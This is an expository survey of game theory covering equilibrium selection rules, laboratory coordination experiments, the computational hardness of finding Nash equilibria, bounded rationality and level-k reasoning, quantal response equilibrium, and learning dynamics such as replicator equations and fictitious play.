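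In *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016), García and van Veelen prove that a path of this kind leads out of every equilibrium in repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict, if the chance of continuing is high enough. They then simulated a population of 512, with no limit on how complicated a policy could become, and it went back and forth between cooperation and defection. They argue that greater intelligence would not end the cycle, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how new policies arise. If they are right, a forecaster should estimate how much time such a population spends cooperating rather than look for a policy it finally settles on.

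Mistakes complicate this conclusion. If players always have some chance of making one, every situation comes up occasionally, so policies that earn the same without mistakes no longer do. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best reply to itself after every sequence of moves. Permanent defection meets this requirement, and so does grim trigger when *d* is above 1/2. Mistakes can therefore make policies stable, but we still don't know which to expect.

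### Rules for choosing an equilibrium

Theorists have proposed several further rules for equilibrium selection, and each adds an assumption about the agents.

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that players look for a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out as the obvious one. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, mentions that considerations of fairness can make an equal division stand out, which would favour 5 and 5 in the demand game. Past experience can also make an equilibrium stand out. Drivers could coordinate just as well by stopping at green lights and going at red ones, but they have learned to expect the opposite. Predicting behaviour from focal points assumes that the same equilibrium stands out to all the players and that they expect this of each other. It therefore requires knowledge of their culture and history as well as their payoffs.

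Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, shows how much a cue that distinguishes players' positions can improve coordination. Two drivers reach a crossing, and each gets 1 if one goes and the other stops, and 0 otherwise. If nothing distinguishes the drivers' positions, then in the only evolutionarily stable outcome half the population goes and half stops, so drivers coordinate half the time. A traffic light that shows green to one and red to the other lets them coordinate every time, without changing the payoffs.

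John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection gave priority to payoff dominance, which picks an equilibrium that every player prefers to all the others. The demand game has no such equilibrium, because a player who gets 8 would not prefer 5. There is one in Mailath's example of a team whose output depends on its least industrious member. A worker who makes a high effort gets 5 if everyone else does too, and 0 if anyone slacks. A worker who makes a low effort gets 3 in any case. The team is in equilibrium if everyone makes a high effort or if everyone makes a low effort, and payoff dominance picks high effort.

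A worker should make a high effort only if there is at least a 60 percent chance that all the others will too. With one colleague, the worker must be at least 60 percent sure of that person, but with nine colleagues who decide independently, the worker must be more than 94 percent sure of each. Payoff dominance therefore assumes that workers trust each other a good deal and expect their colleagues to be just as trusting.

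Harsanyi and Selten also defined risk dominance, which accounts for uncertainty about what the other player will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two policies, the risk-dominant policy is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to follow either. In a team of two, high effort has an expected payoff of 2.5 against such an opponent and low effort has a payoff of 3, so low effort is risk-dominant.

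Theorists usually apply this rule to the repeated prisoner's dilemma by reducing the game to a choice between grim trigger and permanent defection. Let *n* be the expected number of rounds. The table shows the expected total for the player who chooses the row.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 3*n* | *n* − 1 |
| **Always defect** | *n* + 4 | *n* |

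If the other player is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger does at least as well as always defecting when 3*n* + (*n* − 1) ≥ (*n* + 4) + *n*, which simplifies to *n* ≥ 2.5. Since *n* is 1/(1 − *d*), the chance of another round must be at least 3/5. If that chance is between 1/2 and 3/5, cooperation is an equilibrium but is too risky for someone with no idea what the other player will do.

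More generally, a player should choose grim trigger if the probability that the other player has chosen it is at least 1/(2*n* − 3).

| Chance of another round | Expected rounds | Probability of grim trigger needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 6% |

Risk dominance assumes that each player thinks the other is about equally likely to cooperate or defect. A player with reason to expect cooperation or defection should use that evidence instead.

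Another approach is to work out which policy a population will follow most of the time in the very long run if its members usually do what has been paying best but occasionally make a mistake. Kandori, Mailath and Rob published a model of this kind in 1993, and so did Young. Suppose 100 workers meet in random pairs and play the team game. If all of them are making a high effort, about 40 must slack by mistake at the same time before slacking becomes the better choice. If all are slacking, about 60 must make a high effort by mistake before the others do better by joining them. When mistakes are rare, 60 at once are far less likely than 40, so the population spends almost all its time at low effort. In symmetric games with two policies, this approach gives the same answer as risk dominance.

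The long run can be extremely long. If each worker independently makes a mistake once in a hundred choices, the chance that 40 make one at the same time is less than 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>. A population of this size that began with high effort would in practice stay there, so its starting point predicts its behavior much better than the long-run rule does.

### Coordination in the laboratory

The best-known test of these rules is an experiment reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), which Crawford describes in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University played a team game for money, without talking. In each round everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each player received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. The table gives the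 payoffs for three of the seven choices.

| Own effort | Others' lowest is 7 | Others' lowest is 4 | Others' lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. All players prefer the equilibrium where everyone chooses 7, so their interests don't conflict. After each round, the experimenters announced the group's lowest effort.

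First-round choices varied widely, but effort fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72 percent of the subjects were choosing 1. The experimenters next made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never lower a subject's earnings. In this version 84 percent chose 7 in the first round and 96 percent by the fifth. The experimenters then restored the cost of effort, and within five rounds 84 percent of the same subjects were choosing 1.

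The subjects evidently understood the game, since nearly all of them chose 7 when it was safe. Payoff dominance failed because choosing 7 was risky when even one other person might choose a lower number. Someone choosing only between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others will. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, this requires about a 95 percent chance that each of the other 14 will choose 7.

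The same payoffs produced different behaviour in pairs. When the experimenters kept the same two people together, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds. When they changed the pairs after every round, effort showed no clear trend. In a single round between two players, 7 and 1 are equally good against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either, so risk dominance favours neither. A player who keeps the same partner can also choose 7 to encourage that partner, which makes no sense if the two won't meet again.

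The long-run rule predicts well in the large groups, for a reason specific to this game. If everyone is at 7 and one person slips to 6, the best reply for all the others is 6. Effort can fall one mistake at a time, but raising it requires the whole group to move together. Crawford points out that this makes the equilibrium at 7 unstable in a large group, even though each player strictly prefers to stay at 7 as long as everyone else does.

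The same three economists also ran a version in which payoffs depended on how close a player was to the group's median effort, so one timid person could do little harm. Within five or ten rounds, and with three minor exceptions, each group of nine settled on the equilibrium determined by its first median, so different groups ended up at different efforts in the same game. The outcome could have been forecast almost perfectly from the first round, whereas a forecast based only on the payoffs and payoff dominance would have been 7 every time.

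### Repeated games with a random end

Dal Bó and Fréchette collected data on the repeated prisoner's dilemma from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The subjects knew the chance that a game would continue for another round, and played a series of repeated games so they could gain experience. The table shows how often they cooperated in the opening round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games. The theoretical conditions treat the money as the subjects' payoffs.

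| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation not an equilibrium** | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| **Cooperation an equilibrium** | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| **Cooperation not risk-dominant** | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| **Cooperation risk-dominant** | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Equilibrium analysis is useful here for ruling cooperation out. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, experienced subjects seldom tried it. In their earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that cooperation can arise with experience only if it is a possible equilibrium action. But where it could be an equilibrium, only about half the subjects cooperated, so proof that cooperation was stable predicted their choices little better than a coin toss. This is evidence against the common assumption in economics that players will cooperate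 whenever an equilibrium allows it.

Cooperation also varied widely around the average. In one set of games with a continuation chance of 0.875 and a small temptation to defect, 86 percent cooperated at the start of the seventh game. In another, with a chance of 0.75, hardly anyone did. If we rescale the payoffs to match Ann and Bob's, this second game differs from theirs only in that someone who cooperates with a defector loses 15 instead of getting 0. That loss doesn't affect whether cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate doesn't expect to suffer it. But for cooperation to be the better choice, a player must now think the other is at least 80 percent likely to play grim trigger, rather than 20 percent.

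Risk dominance captures this difference and predicts better, though far from perfectly. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as in games with a single round. When it was risk-dominant, many still defected. Cooperation rates were high only where a player needed very little confidence that the other would cooperate, as in the bottom rows of the probability table above.

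Subjects' own histories also mattered. Those whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next partner, who was usually someone else. A previous game of 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points. Two groups with identical payoffs could therefore come to behave differently because of who met whom early on. People in the same group didn't always settle on the same policy either. In most of the experiments where researchers estimated subjects' policies or asked for them, permanent defection, grim trigger and tit for tat together made up the majority, and often all three were present.

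*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) tests how much of this hesitation comes from doubt about the other player. In the experiment, 100 students played against a computer and were told that it would follow grim trigger. Given the payoffs, the best policy was to cooperate if the chance of another round was above 1/2 and defect if it was below. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent when the chance was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7. Duffy and colleagues calculate from Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates that cooperation among inexperienced people playing each other would have risen only from 45.5 to 56 percent. Doubt about the other player therefore seems to explain much of the weak response to the chance of another round, but not every departure from the best policy. When the chance was 0.7, about a quarter of first moves were still defections, and 52 percent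 of the students at some point cooperated after defecting in the same game, although they knew that the computer would never cooperate again.

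## What if agents cannot work out the rational policy?

Some of the students who defected against Duffy and colleagues' computer probably hadn't worked out the best policy, which takes a little algebra.

In 1955, Herbert Simon proposed that the theory of rational choice replace the all-knowing agent of economics with one that has only the information and computing power that real organisms have. He later used the term "bounded rationality" for decision-making with limited time, memory, information or computing power. In one of his examples, a person selling a house decides what price would be good enough and accepts the first offer that reaches it. Simon later called this "satisficing".

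Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $2,000. If the seller has an offer of *r* thousand dollars, waiting for one more brings an expected improvement of (200 − *r*)²/200 thousand. This equals the cost of waiting when *r* is 180, so the best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $180,000. Few sellers know the range of offers or the cost of waiting well enough to calculate this. But a seller who accepts the first offer of at least $170,000 earns only about $1,700 less on average. A forecaster who relied on the optimal policy would predict this seller's average earnings fairly accurately, but would wrongly expect the seller to reject offers between $170,000 and $180,000.

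### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Papadimitriou and Piliouras recall in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* that computer scientists who took up game theory found two features of the Nash equilibrium awkward. Many games have several equilibria, and finding even one seemed to take exponential time. In a two-player game, the calculation is routine once you know which moves each player sometimes uses in equilibrium. But those moves can be hard to identify, because a player with 50 moves can use any of about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations of them.

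A proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete confirmed this suspicion. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, describes PPAD as a class of problems that must have a solution because of a particular combinatorial principle. The standard example of the principle is a problem called End of a Line. It involves a vast number of points, some of them joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given one point where a line begins, the task is to find an end, or the beginning of another line. An end must exist because the line can't branch or run back into itself.

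You have only a short program that gives the neighbours of any point you ask about. If each point has a label of 100 binary digits, there can be about 10<sup>30</sup> points. Following the line at a billion steps a second could take 40 trillion years, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every such program.

Finding a Nash equilibrium belongs to this class because a classic algorithm, Lemke–Howson, finds one by following a line of this kind. The problem is "complete" because a computer can also quickly turn any End of a Line problem into a game whose equilibria give the answer. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved this for games with four players, and how Chen and Deng then proved it for two. A method that quickly found an equilibrium in every game would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly,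 which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

Groups of agents are limited in the same way. If equilibria are hard to compute, people or firms cannot always reach them quickly, because otherwise a computer could find them quickly by simulating those people or firms. Some economists doubt that theorems about this difficulty matter for economics. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) replies that if the existence of equilibria is relevant to economic debates, the difficulty of finding them is relevant too.

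PPAD-completeness is a worst-case result, however. It means that some games are probably intractable, but these may not be the games people actually play. Anyone can solve the demand game by checking nine cells. Computers can quickly solve any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as long as they can store its full table of payoffs. Chess is such a game, but its table would be too large to store. Lemke–Howson is often fast in practice too, although it takes exponential time on some games.

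Hard games are probably not just isolated cases that would become easy if their payoffs were slightly different. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that even after every payoff is changed slightly at random, no algorithm is fast on average for every original game, unless randomized algorithms can solve all of PPAD quickly. The theorem does not establish how often a market or an arms race resembles one of the hard games. It gives forecasters a reason not to assume that agents will find the equilibrium of a large game, but little reason to doubt that they can find the equilibrium of a small one.

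### Near-equilibria and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Perhaps agents need only get close to an equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching. For a two-player game with *n* moves each, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds one, and its running time is about *n* raised to a power proportional to log *n*. This grows more slowly than exponential time but is still impractical for large games. If the power is log<sub>2</sub> *n*, a game with 1,000 moves per player takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

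Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gave evidence that no algorithm can do much better when ε is a small enough constant. Fast algorithms exist for larger errors. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the best known fast algorithm for two players guarantees an error of about 0.31, so a player could still be missing out on nearly a third of the range of payoffs. They also show, under the same assumption as Rubinstein, that for any fixed ε below 1 there is some number of players at which no fast algorithm can guarantee an error of ε or less.

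Some results of this kind depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables meets a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*cn*</sup> for some fixed *c* above 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

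| Task | What the hardness proof assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find an exact equilibrium | Some PPAD problems have no fast algorithm | Unaffected |
| Decide whether some equilibrium uses a given move | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Find a near-equilibrium for two players | Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD | Assumption still open |
| Find a near-equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Proof lost its premise, but a slightly weaker bound probably survives |

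*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) covers the result that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium in which a given move is played. Under the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm. The result matters for equilibrium selection because finding an equilibrium with a particular property may be harder for an agent than finding any equilibrium at all.

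Rubinstein's assumption has a similar name, but it is that solving End of a Line takes time roughly exponential in the length of the program. The new algorithms help with End of a Line too, since one can write the search for an end as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size. But Deng and colleagues note that the assumption already allowed for savings this small.

The last result in the table is from Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015). Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues show that many bounds still hold, slightly weakened, under an older hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms don't contradict. They don't discuss equilibria, but their theorem seems to cover the 2015 result, because the 2015 proof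 turns a 3-SAT problem of size *s* into a game with roughly 2<sup>√*s*</sup> moves.

None of this makes equilibria easier for real agents to find. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

### Players that can't count to the last round

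Besides keeping agents from finding the rational policy, limits can change which policy is rational. In 1985 the game theorist Abraham Neyman published a model of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player must choose a finite automaton to play for it. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

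Suppose Ann and Bob will play exactly 100 rounds and Bob's automaton plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout would earn Ann 300. Cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting would earn her 302, but her automaton would have to keep track of the round. Bob's automaton cooperates every time, so its moves don't indicate which round it is. Ann's automaton therefore needs a different state for each round, because if it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same loop and never defect.

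With 99 states, the latest round in which Ann's automaton can start defecting is round 99. She then earns 3 in each of the first 98 rounds, 5 in round 99 and 1 in round 100, for a total of 300 again. She earns less if she starts earlier. So if both automata have between 2 and 99 states, grim trigger is a best reply to itself, and cooperation in every round is an equilibrium. Backward induction fails even though both players know the number of rounds and have no doubts about each other.

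Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 1994 that near-complete cooperation can survive even if the automata have more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states doesn't grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The players begin with a complicated exchange of moves, and keeping track of it uses up the states each automaton would need to count the rounds.

The model is an odd description of people, since its players cannot count to 100 and most people can. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium. But the model does show that a proof of rationality holds only for agents with particular abilities. When the players cannot count to 100, the same payoffs support an equilibrium that gives both of them three times as much.

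### The cost of thinking

Neyman's players have a limited number of states but no preference for using fewer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (not the computer scientist cited above) studied players who prefer the simpler of two automata when both earn the same payoff. In a 1986 paper, he showed that this preference can undermine cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no last round. When two grim-trigger players meet, neither ever uses its defecting state, so each would rather drop it. But an automaton without that state always cooperates, so the other player can exploit it.

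A game may have no equilibrium if thinking reduces the players' payoffs. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass showed this for rock-paper-scissors, and the same argument works for the coin game in which Rowena wins if the coins match and Colin wins if they differ. Suppose choosing at random slightly reduces a player's payoff. Then always showing heads or always showing tails must do better than randomizing, because at least one of them wins at least as often and avoids the reduction. So neither player randomizes in equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, one of them is certain to lose and would do better by showing the other side. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium only if randomizing doesn't reduce payoffs.

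Deciding how long to think is also a problem. Suppose someone can either take $4 or try a puzzle that pays $10 if they solve it. If they would need $7 to make up for the effort of solving it, they should take the $4. But people often can't tell how hard a puzzle is before trying it. They could estimate the effort first, but estimating takes effort too, and so does deciding how carefully to estimate. *How to Decide How to Decide How to…*, a 1991 paper by the economist Barton Lipman, showed that this regress can have a consistent solution. But proving that a solution exists doesn't show that the person with the puzzle could find it.

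Simon's seller avoids the regress by accepting the first offer that is good enough instead of trying to optimize. But forecasters then can't derive what counts as good enough from the seller's payoffs, so they have to observe it.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

Researchers can estimate how many steps of reasoning people take by using a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Alain Ledoux used an early version in 1981 as a tiebreaker for about 4,000 readers of his French puzzle magazine.

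Two thirds of the average can't exceed 66.7, so no one has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, no one has a reason to guess above 44.4 or, by the same reasoning, above 29.6. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leaves only 0, which is the equilibrium.

The level-k model assumes that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. Level-0 players don't think about the others. The model usually assumes they choose at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and guesses 22. Level 3 guesses 15, level 4 guesses 10, and so on towards 0.

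In an experiment that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, students' first guesses averaged between 36 and 37. Many were near 33 or 22, and almost none were near 0. When the students played again knowing the earlier results, their guesses fell from round to round. Several newspapers later ran the game as a contest for their readers.

| Newspaper | Entries | Average guess | Two thirds of it |
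|---|---|---|---|
| ***Financial Times*** (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| ***Expansión*** (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| ***Politiken*** (Denmark) | 19,196 | about 33 | about 22 |

Readers had time to think and could consult friends, which may explain why two of the averages are well below Nagel's. Bosch-Domènech, Nagel and two colleagues found that guesses in such contests clustered at 33, 22 and 0, so some readers did follow the argument all the way. Those readers lost, since 0 did not win any of these three contests. The proof that 0 is the equilibrium is correct, but it gives you a reason to guess 0 only if you believe that nearly everyone else will follow it too.

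A guess of 22 might therefore come from someone who can't reason any further, or from someone who can but doubts that others will. In an experiment published in 2012, Agranov and colleagues changed what players believed about their opponents' sophistication, and the players changed their own level of reasoning, so a player's level depends partly on those beliefs.

In a version with only two players, guessing 0 can never lose, so a player's beliefs about the other don't matter. Two thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two guesses, so it is always closer to the lower one. Yet when Grosskopf and Nagel ran this version, only about 10 percent of students and 37 percent of the economists and psychologists they tested at conferences guessed 0. This is strong evidence that many people, including trained ones, don't find the rational policy even when it takes only one step of reasoning.

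The cognitive hierarchy model differs from the level-k model in assuming that players know the others are at various lower levels and reply to the mixture. Camerer, Ho and Chong, who proposed the model in 2004, found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fits many games. With their usual formula for how common each level is, level 2 guesses 27, level 3 guesses 24, and the predicted average of all guesses is between 33 and 34. Even a player who takes many steps guesses about 22 rather than 0, because they expect most people to take fewer steps.

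### Players who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, takes a different approach. Its players can reason about each other without limit, but they make mistakes, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, give the usual formula. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of move *a*, the probability of choosing it is

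P(*a*) = e<sup>λ*u*(*a*)</sup> / (the sum of e<sup>λ*u*(*b*)</sup> over all available moves *b*).

The number λ measures precision. When λ is 0, the player chooses at random, and as λ grows, the player gets closer to always choosing a best reply. The agent in the demand game had expected payoffs of 2, 4 and 2.4 from claiming 2, 5 and 8. If λ is 1, it claims 2 about 10 percent of the time, 5 about 75 percent and 8 about 15 percent. If λ is 3, it claims 5 about 99 percent of the time.

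For an equilibrium, the players' beliefs must also match these error-prone choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays 1 + *q* more than cooperating when the other player cooperates with probability *q*. If both players cooperate with the same probability, it must satisfy

*q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>λ(1 + *q*)</sup>).

With λ at 1, the solution is about 23 percent, and with λ at 3 it is about 4 percent.

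When players move in turn, small chances of error can add up to a large change in behaviour. In the six-move centipede game, backward induction implies that Ann stops at once. The table shows how often each player continues when they reach a move, assuming λ is 1.

| Ann, move 1 | Bob, move 2 | Ann, move 3 | Bob, move 4 | Ann, move 5 | Bob, move 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 74% | 65% | 56% | 45% | 27% |

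At move 6, Bob loses 1 by continuing. But because he makes this mistake 27 percent of the time, Ann loses only about 0.2 on average by continuing at move 5. That makes continuing the better choice for Bob at move 4, and its advantage is even larger at earlier moves. Ann is right to continue at move 1 because, knowing that neither of them is perfectly rational, she can expect about 3.5 from continuing and 2 from stopping.

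### Can these models explain anything at all?

Critics object that these models give researchers too much freedom. In the level-k model, a researcher can choose how level-0 players behave. In the demand game, if level 0 chooses at random, level 1 and every higher level claim 5, which is worth 3.3 on average to level 1. If level 0 plays safe and claims 2, level 1 claims 8, level 2 claims 2, and higher levels keep alternating between 8 and 2. So a researcher who can choose level 0's behavior after seeing the data can explain a fair split, a lopsided split or incompatible claims.

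Quantal response equilibrium has a similar problem. In the prisoner's dilemma above, researchers can fit any rate of cooperation above 0 and up to 50 percent by choosing λ. If they may also choose the statistical pattern of the errors freely, a good fit is no evidence for the model, because Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in 2008 that it can then fit any behaviour in any single game with simultaneous moves.

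The usual formula is less permissive. It can't explain a cooperation rate of 60 percent at any λ, because it assumes that players make costly mistakes less often, and such players can't choose the worse move more than half the time. It also becomes much easier to refute once researchers use the λ from one game to predict behavior in another. Suppose 23 percent of players cooperate in the original game, which implies a λ of 1. If the experimenter then lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4, defecting always pays exactly 1 more than cooperating, and the model predicts that 27 percent will cooperate. Researchers can test that prediction on players whose choices weren't used to estimate λ.

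Researchers do test models this way, fitting the parameters to one set of data and scoring the predictions on another. Extra flexibility that only fits noise in the first set then makes the predictions worse. Zhuang, Di and Wu (*Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, 2014) made a preliminary comparison with published experiments. They found that, in certain games, quantal response equilibria that are stable when players keep adjusting to each other predict better than Nash equilibria. Wright and Leyton-Brown had earlier compared many such models on held-out data, and a cognitive hierarchy model whose players make quantal errors did best.

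Richer descriptions of level 0 have improved predictions substantially, according to Wright and Leyton-Brown, but they also raise a version of the critics' worry again. A description flexible enough to fit the data well might contain hidden strategic reasoning, so it would no longer describe someone who ignores the other players' thinking. Their 2020 paper therefore restricts level-0 rules to those that score each outcome with a single number, such as the player's own payoff or the total for everyone, and choose using only those scores. They prove that no such rule can both respond to the other players' incentives and pursue the player's own interests in the way strategic reasoning requires. A modeller can then use data to choose among these rules without mistaking strategic players for naive ones.

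## Do learning and selection bring agents to the rational policy?

Nagel's students guessed lower each time they played, and with enough rounds they might have reached 0 without anyone working out why. Economists often defend equilibrium predictions by arguing that agents can use trial and imitation instead of calculation, and that firms that keep making poor decisions go bankrupt. Mailath reviews the usual reasons for expecting equilibrium, finds learning the most convincing, and concludes that agents eventually reach a Nash equilibrium in a range of settings.

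His main reason is that if learning settles anywhere, it should settle at an equilibrium. If behaviour settled anywhere else, at least one agent could do better by switching policies, and should eventually notice because its surroundings had stopped changing. This assumes that the agent thinks of trying the better policy. But the argument doesn't show that behaviour ever settles.

### Copying success

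The standard model of selection in a large population is the replicator equation. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the population that follows policy *i*, *u<sub>i</sub>* is what that policy earns on average, and *ū* is the average for everyone, then

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *x<sub>i</sub>*(*u<sub>i</sub>* − *ū*).

A policy spreads if its payoff is above average, and the ratio between two policies' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from defecting is always at least 1 higher than the payoff from cooperating, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows at least 2.7-fold per unit of time. A population with 1 percent defectors will have 99 percent within about nine units. This process removes every strictly dominated policy, and then every policy that becomes strictly dominated once those are gone. Selection therefore eliminates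 the same policies as common belief in rationality, without requiring agents to believe anything.

Rock-paper-scissors is harder. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a draw pays nothing. In the only equilibrium, players choose each move a third of the time. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares of the population playing rock, paper and scissors, rock earns *s* − *p*, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The population's average payoff is always 0, so

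d*r*/d*t* = *r*(*s* − *p*), d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r* − *s*), d*s*/d*t* = *s*(*p* − *r*).

The three percentage growth rates add up to 0, so the product of the three shares, *rps*, never changes. If half the population starts with rock and a quarter with each of the others, the product is 1/32. It would be 1/27 at the equilibrium, so the population never reaches it. Instead, paper spreads at the expense of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors, and rock's share swings between 19 and 50 percent forever.

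Yet the long-run average matches the equilibrium exactly. Over a full cycle, rock's share returns to where it began, so its growth rate, *s* − *p*, must average 0. Scissors and paper therefore have the same average share. By the same argument, so does rock, which means each averages one third. A forecast of one third for each is accurate as a long-run average, though it will be wrong on most days.

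In rock-paper-scissors, if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the population spirals in to the equilibrium. If a loss subtracts more, the swings grow. The equilibrium is a third of each move in both cases, so a forecaster who knows only the equilibrium can't tell whether the population will approach it.

### Learning from the record

In fictitious play, a learning rule from around 1950, each player assumes that the other will choose each move with the same frequency as in the past, and plays a best reply. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies of the players' moves approach an equilibrium.

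But agents can match the equilibrium frequencies without ever coordinating. The two drivers at the crossing each get 1 if only one of them goes. Suppose both go the first time, and both go whenever the record leaves them indifferent. After the first meeting, each has seen the other go, so both stop. The record is then even, so both go again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each goes half the time, as in the equilibrium where both toss a coin. Tossing coins would let them coordinate in half their meetings, but here they never do. The example requires the drivers to start alike and break ties alike.

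In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley found a game in which even the average frequencies of moves never settle under fictitious play. It is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss or a tie scores 0. Fictitious play here means playing whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. Suppose Rowena has mostly played paper, so Colin plays scissors. Once scissors has become his most frequent move, she switches to rock, and once rock has become hers, he switches to paper. Each new move takes longer to become the most frequent, because there are more past rounds to outweigh. The runs grow in proportion to the number of rounds already played, so the frequencies keep swinging by as much as before.

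Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, list some kinds of games for which learning rules with guaranteed convergence do exist:

- two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss,
- two-player potential games, in which some single number rises whenever either player's switch raises that player's own payoff,
- games that repeated deletion of dominated policies reduces to one outcome.

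In a potential game, a single number rises whenever one player switches to a strategy that raises their own payoff. A game in which both players always get the same payoff is an example, because the shared payoff is such a number. In a finite game the number can't rise forever, so the switching must end. Outside such special classes, general guarantees that it will end are very hard to find.

### Learning by updating beliefs

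Fictitious play may fail because it treats the opponent as playing with fixed frequencies, when the opponent is learning too. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who can consider any policy for the whole repeated game. Each player starts with probabilities for the policies the others might be following, updates them by Bayes' rule, and always chooses a best reply. If these beliefs are compatible with the policies actually chosen, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game.

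The beliefs are compatible if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to what the others are really doing. To see why even a small probability is enough, suppose Bob's policy never randomizes and Ann initially gives it a 1 percent chance. The probability she assigns to his whole sequence of moves can then never fall below 1 percent. But that probability at least halves whenever he makes a move to which she gave a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most six times, however long they play, because a seventh would take the probability below 1 percent.

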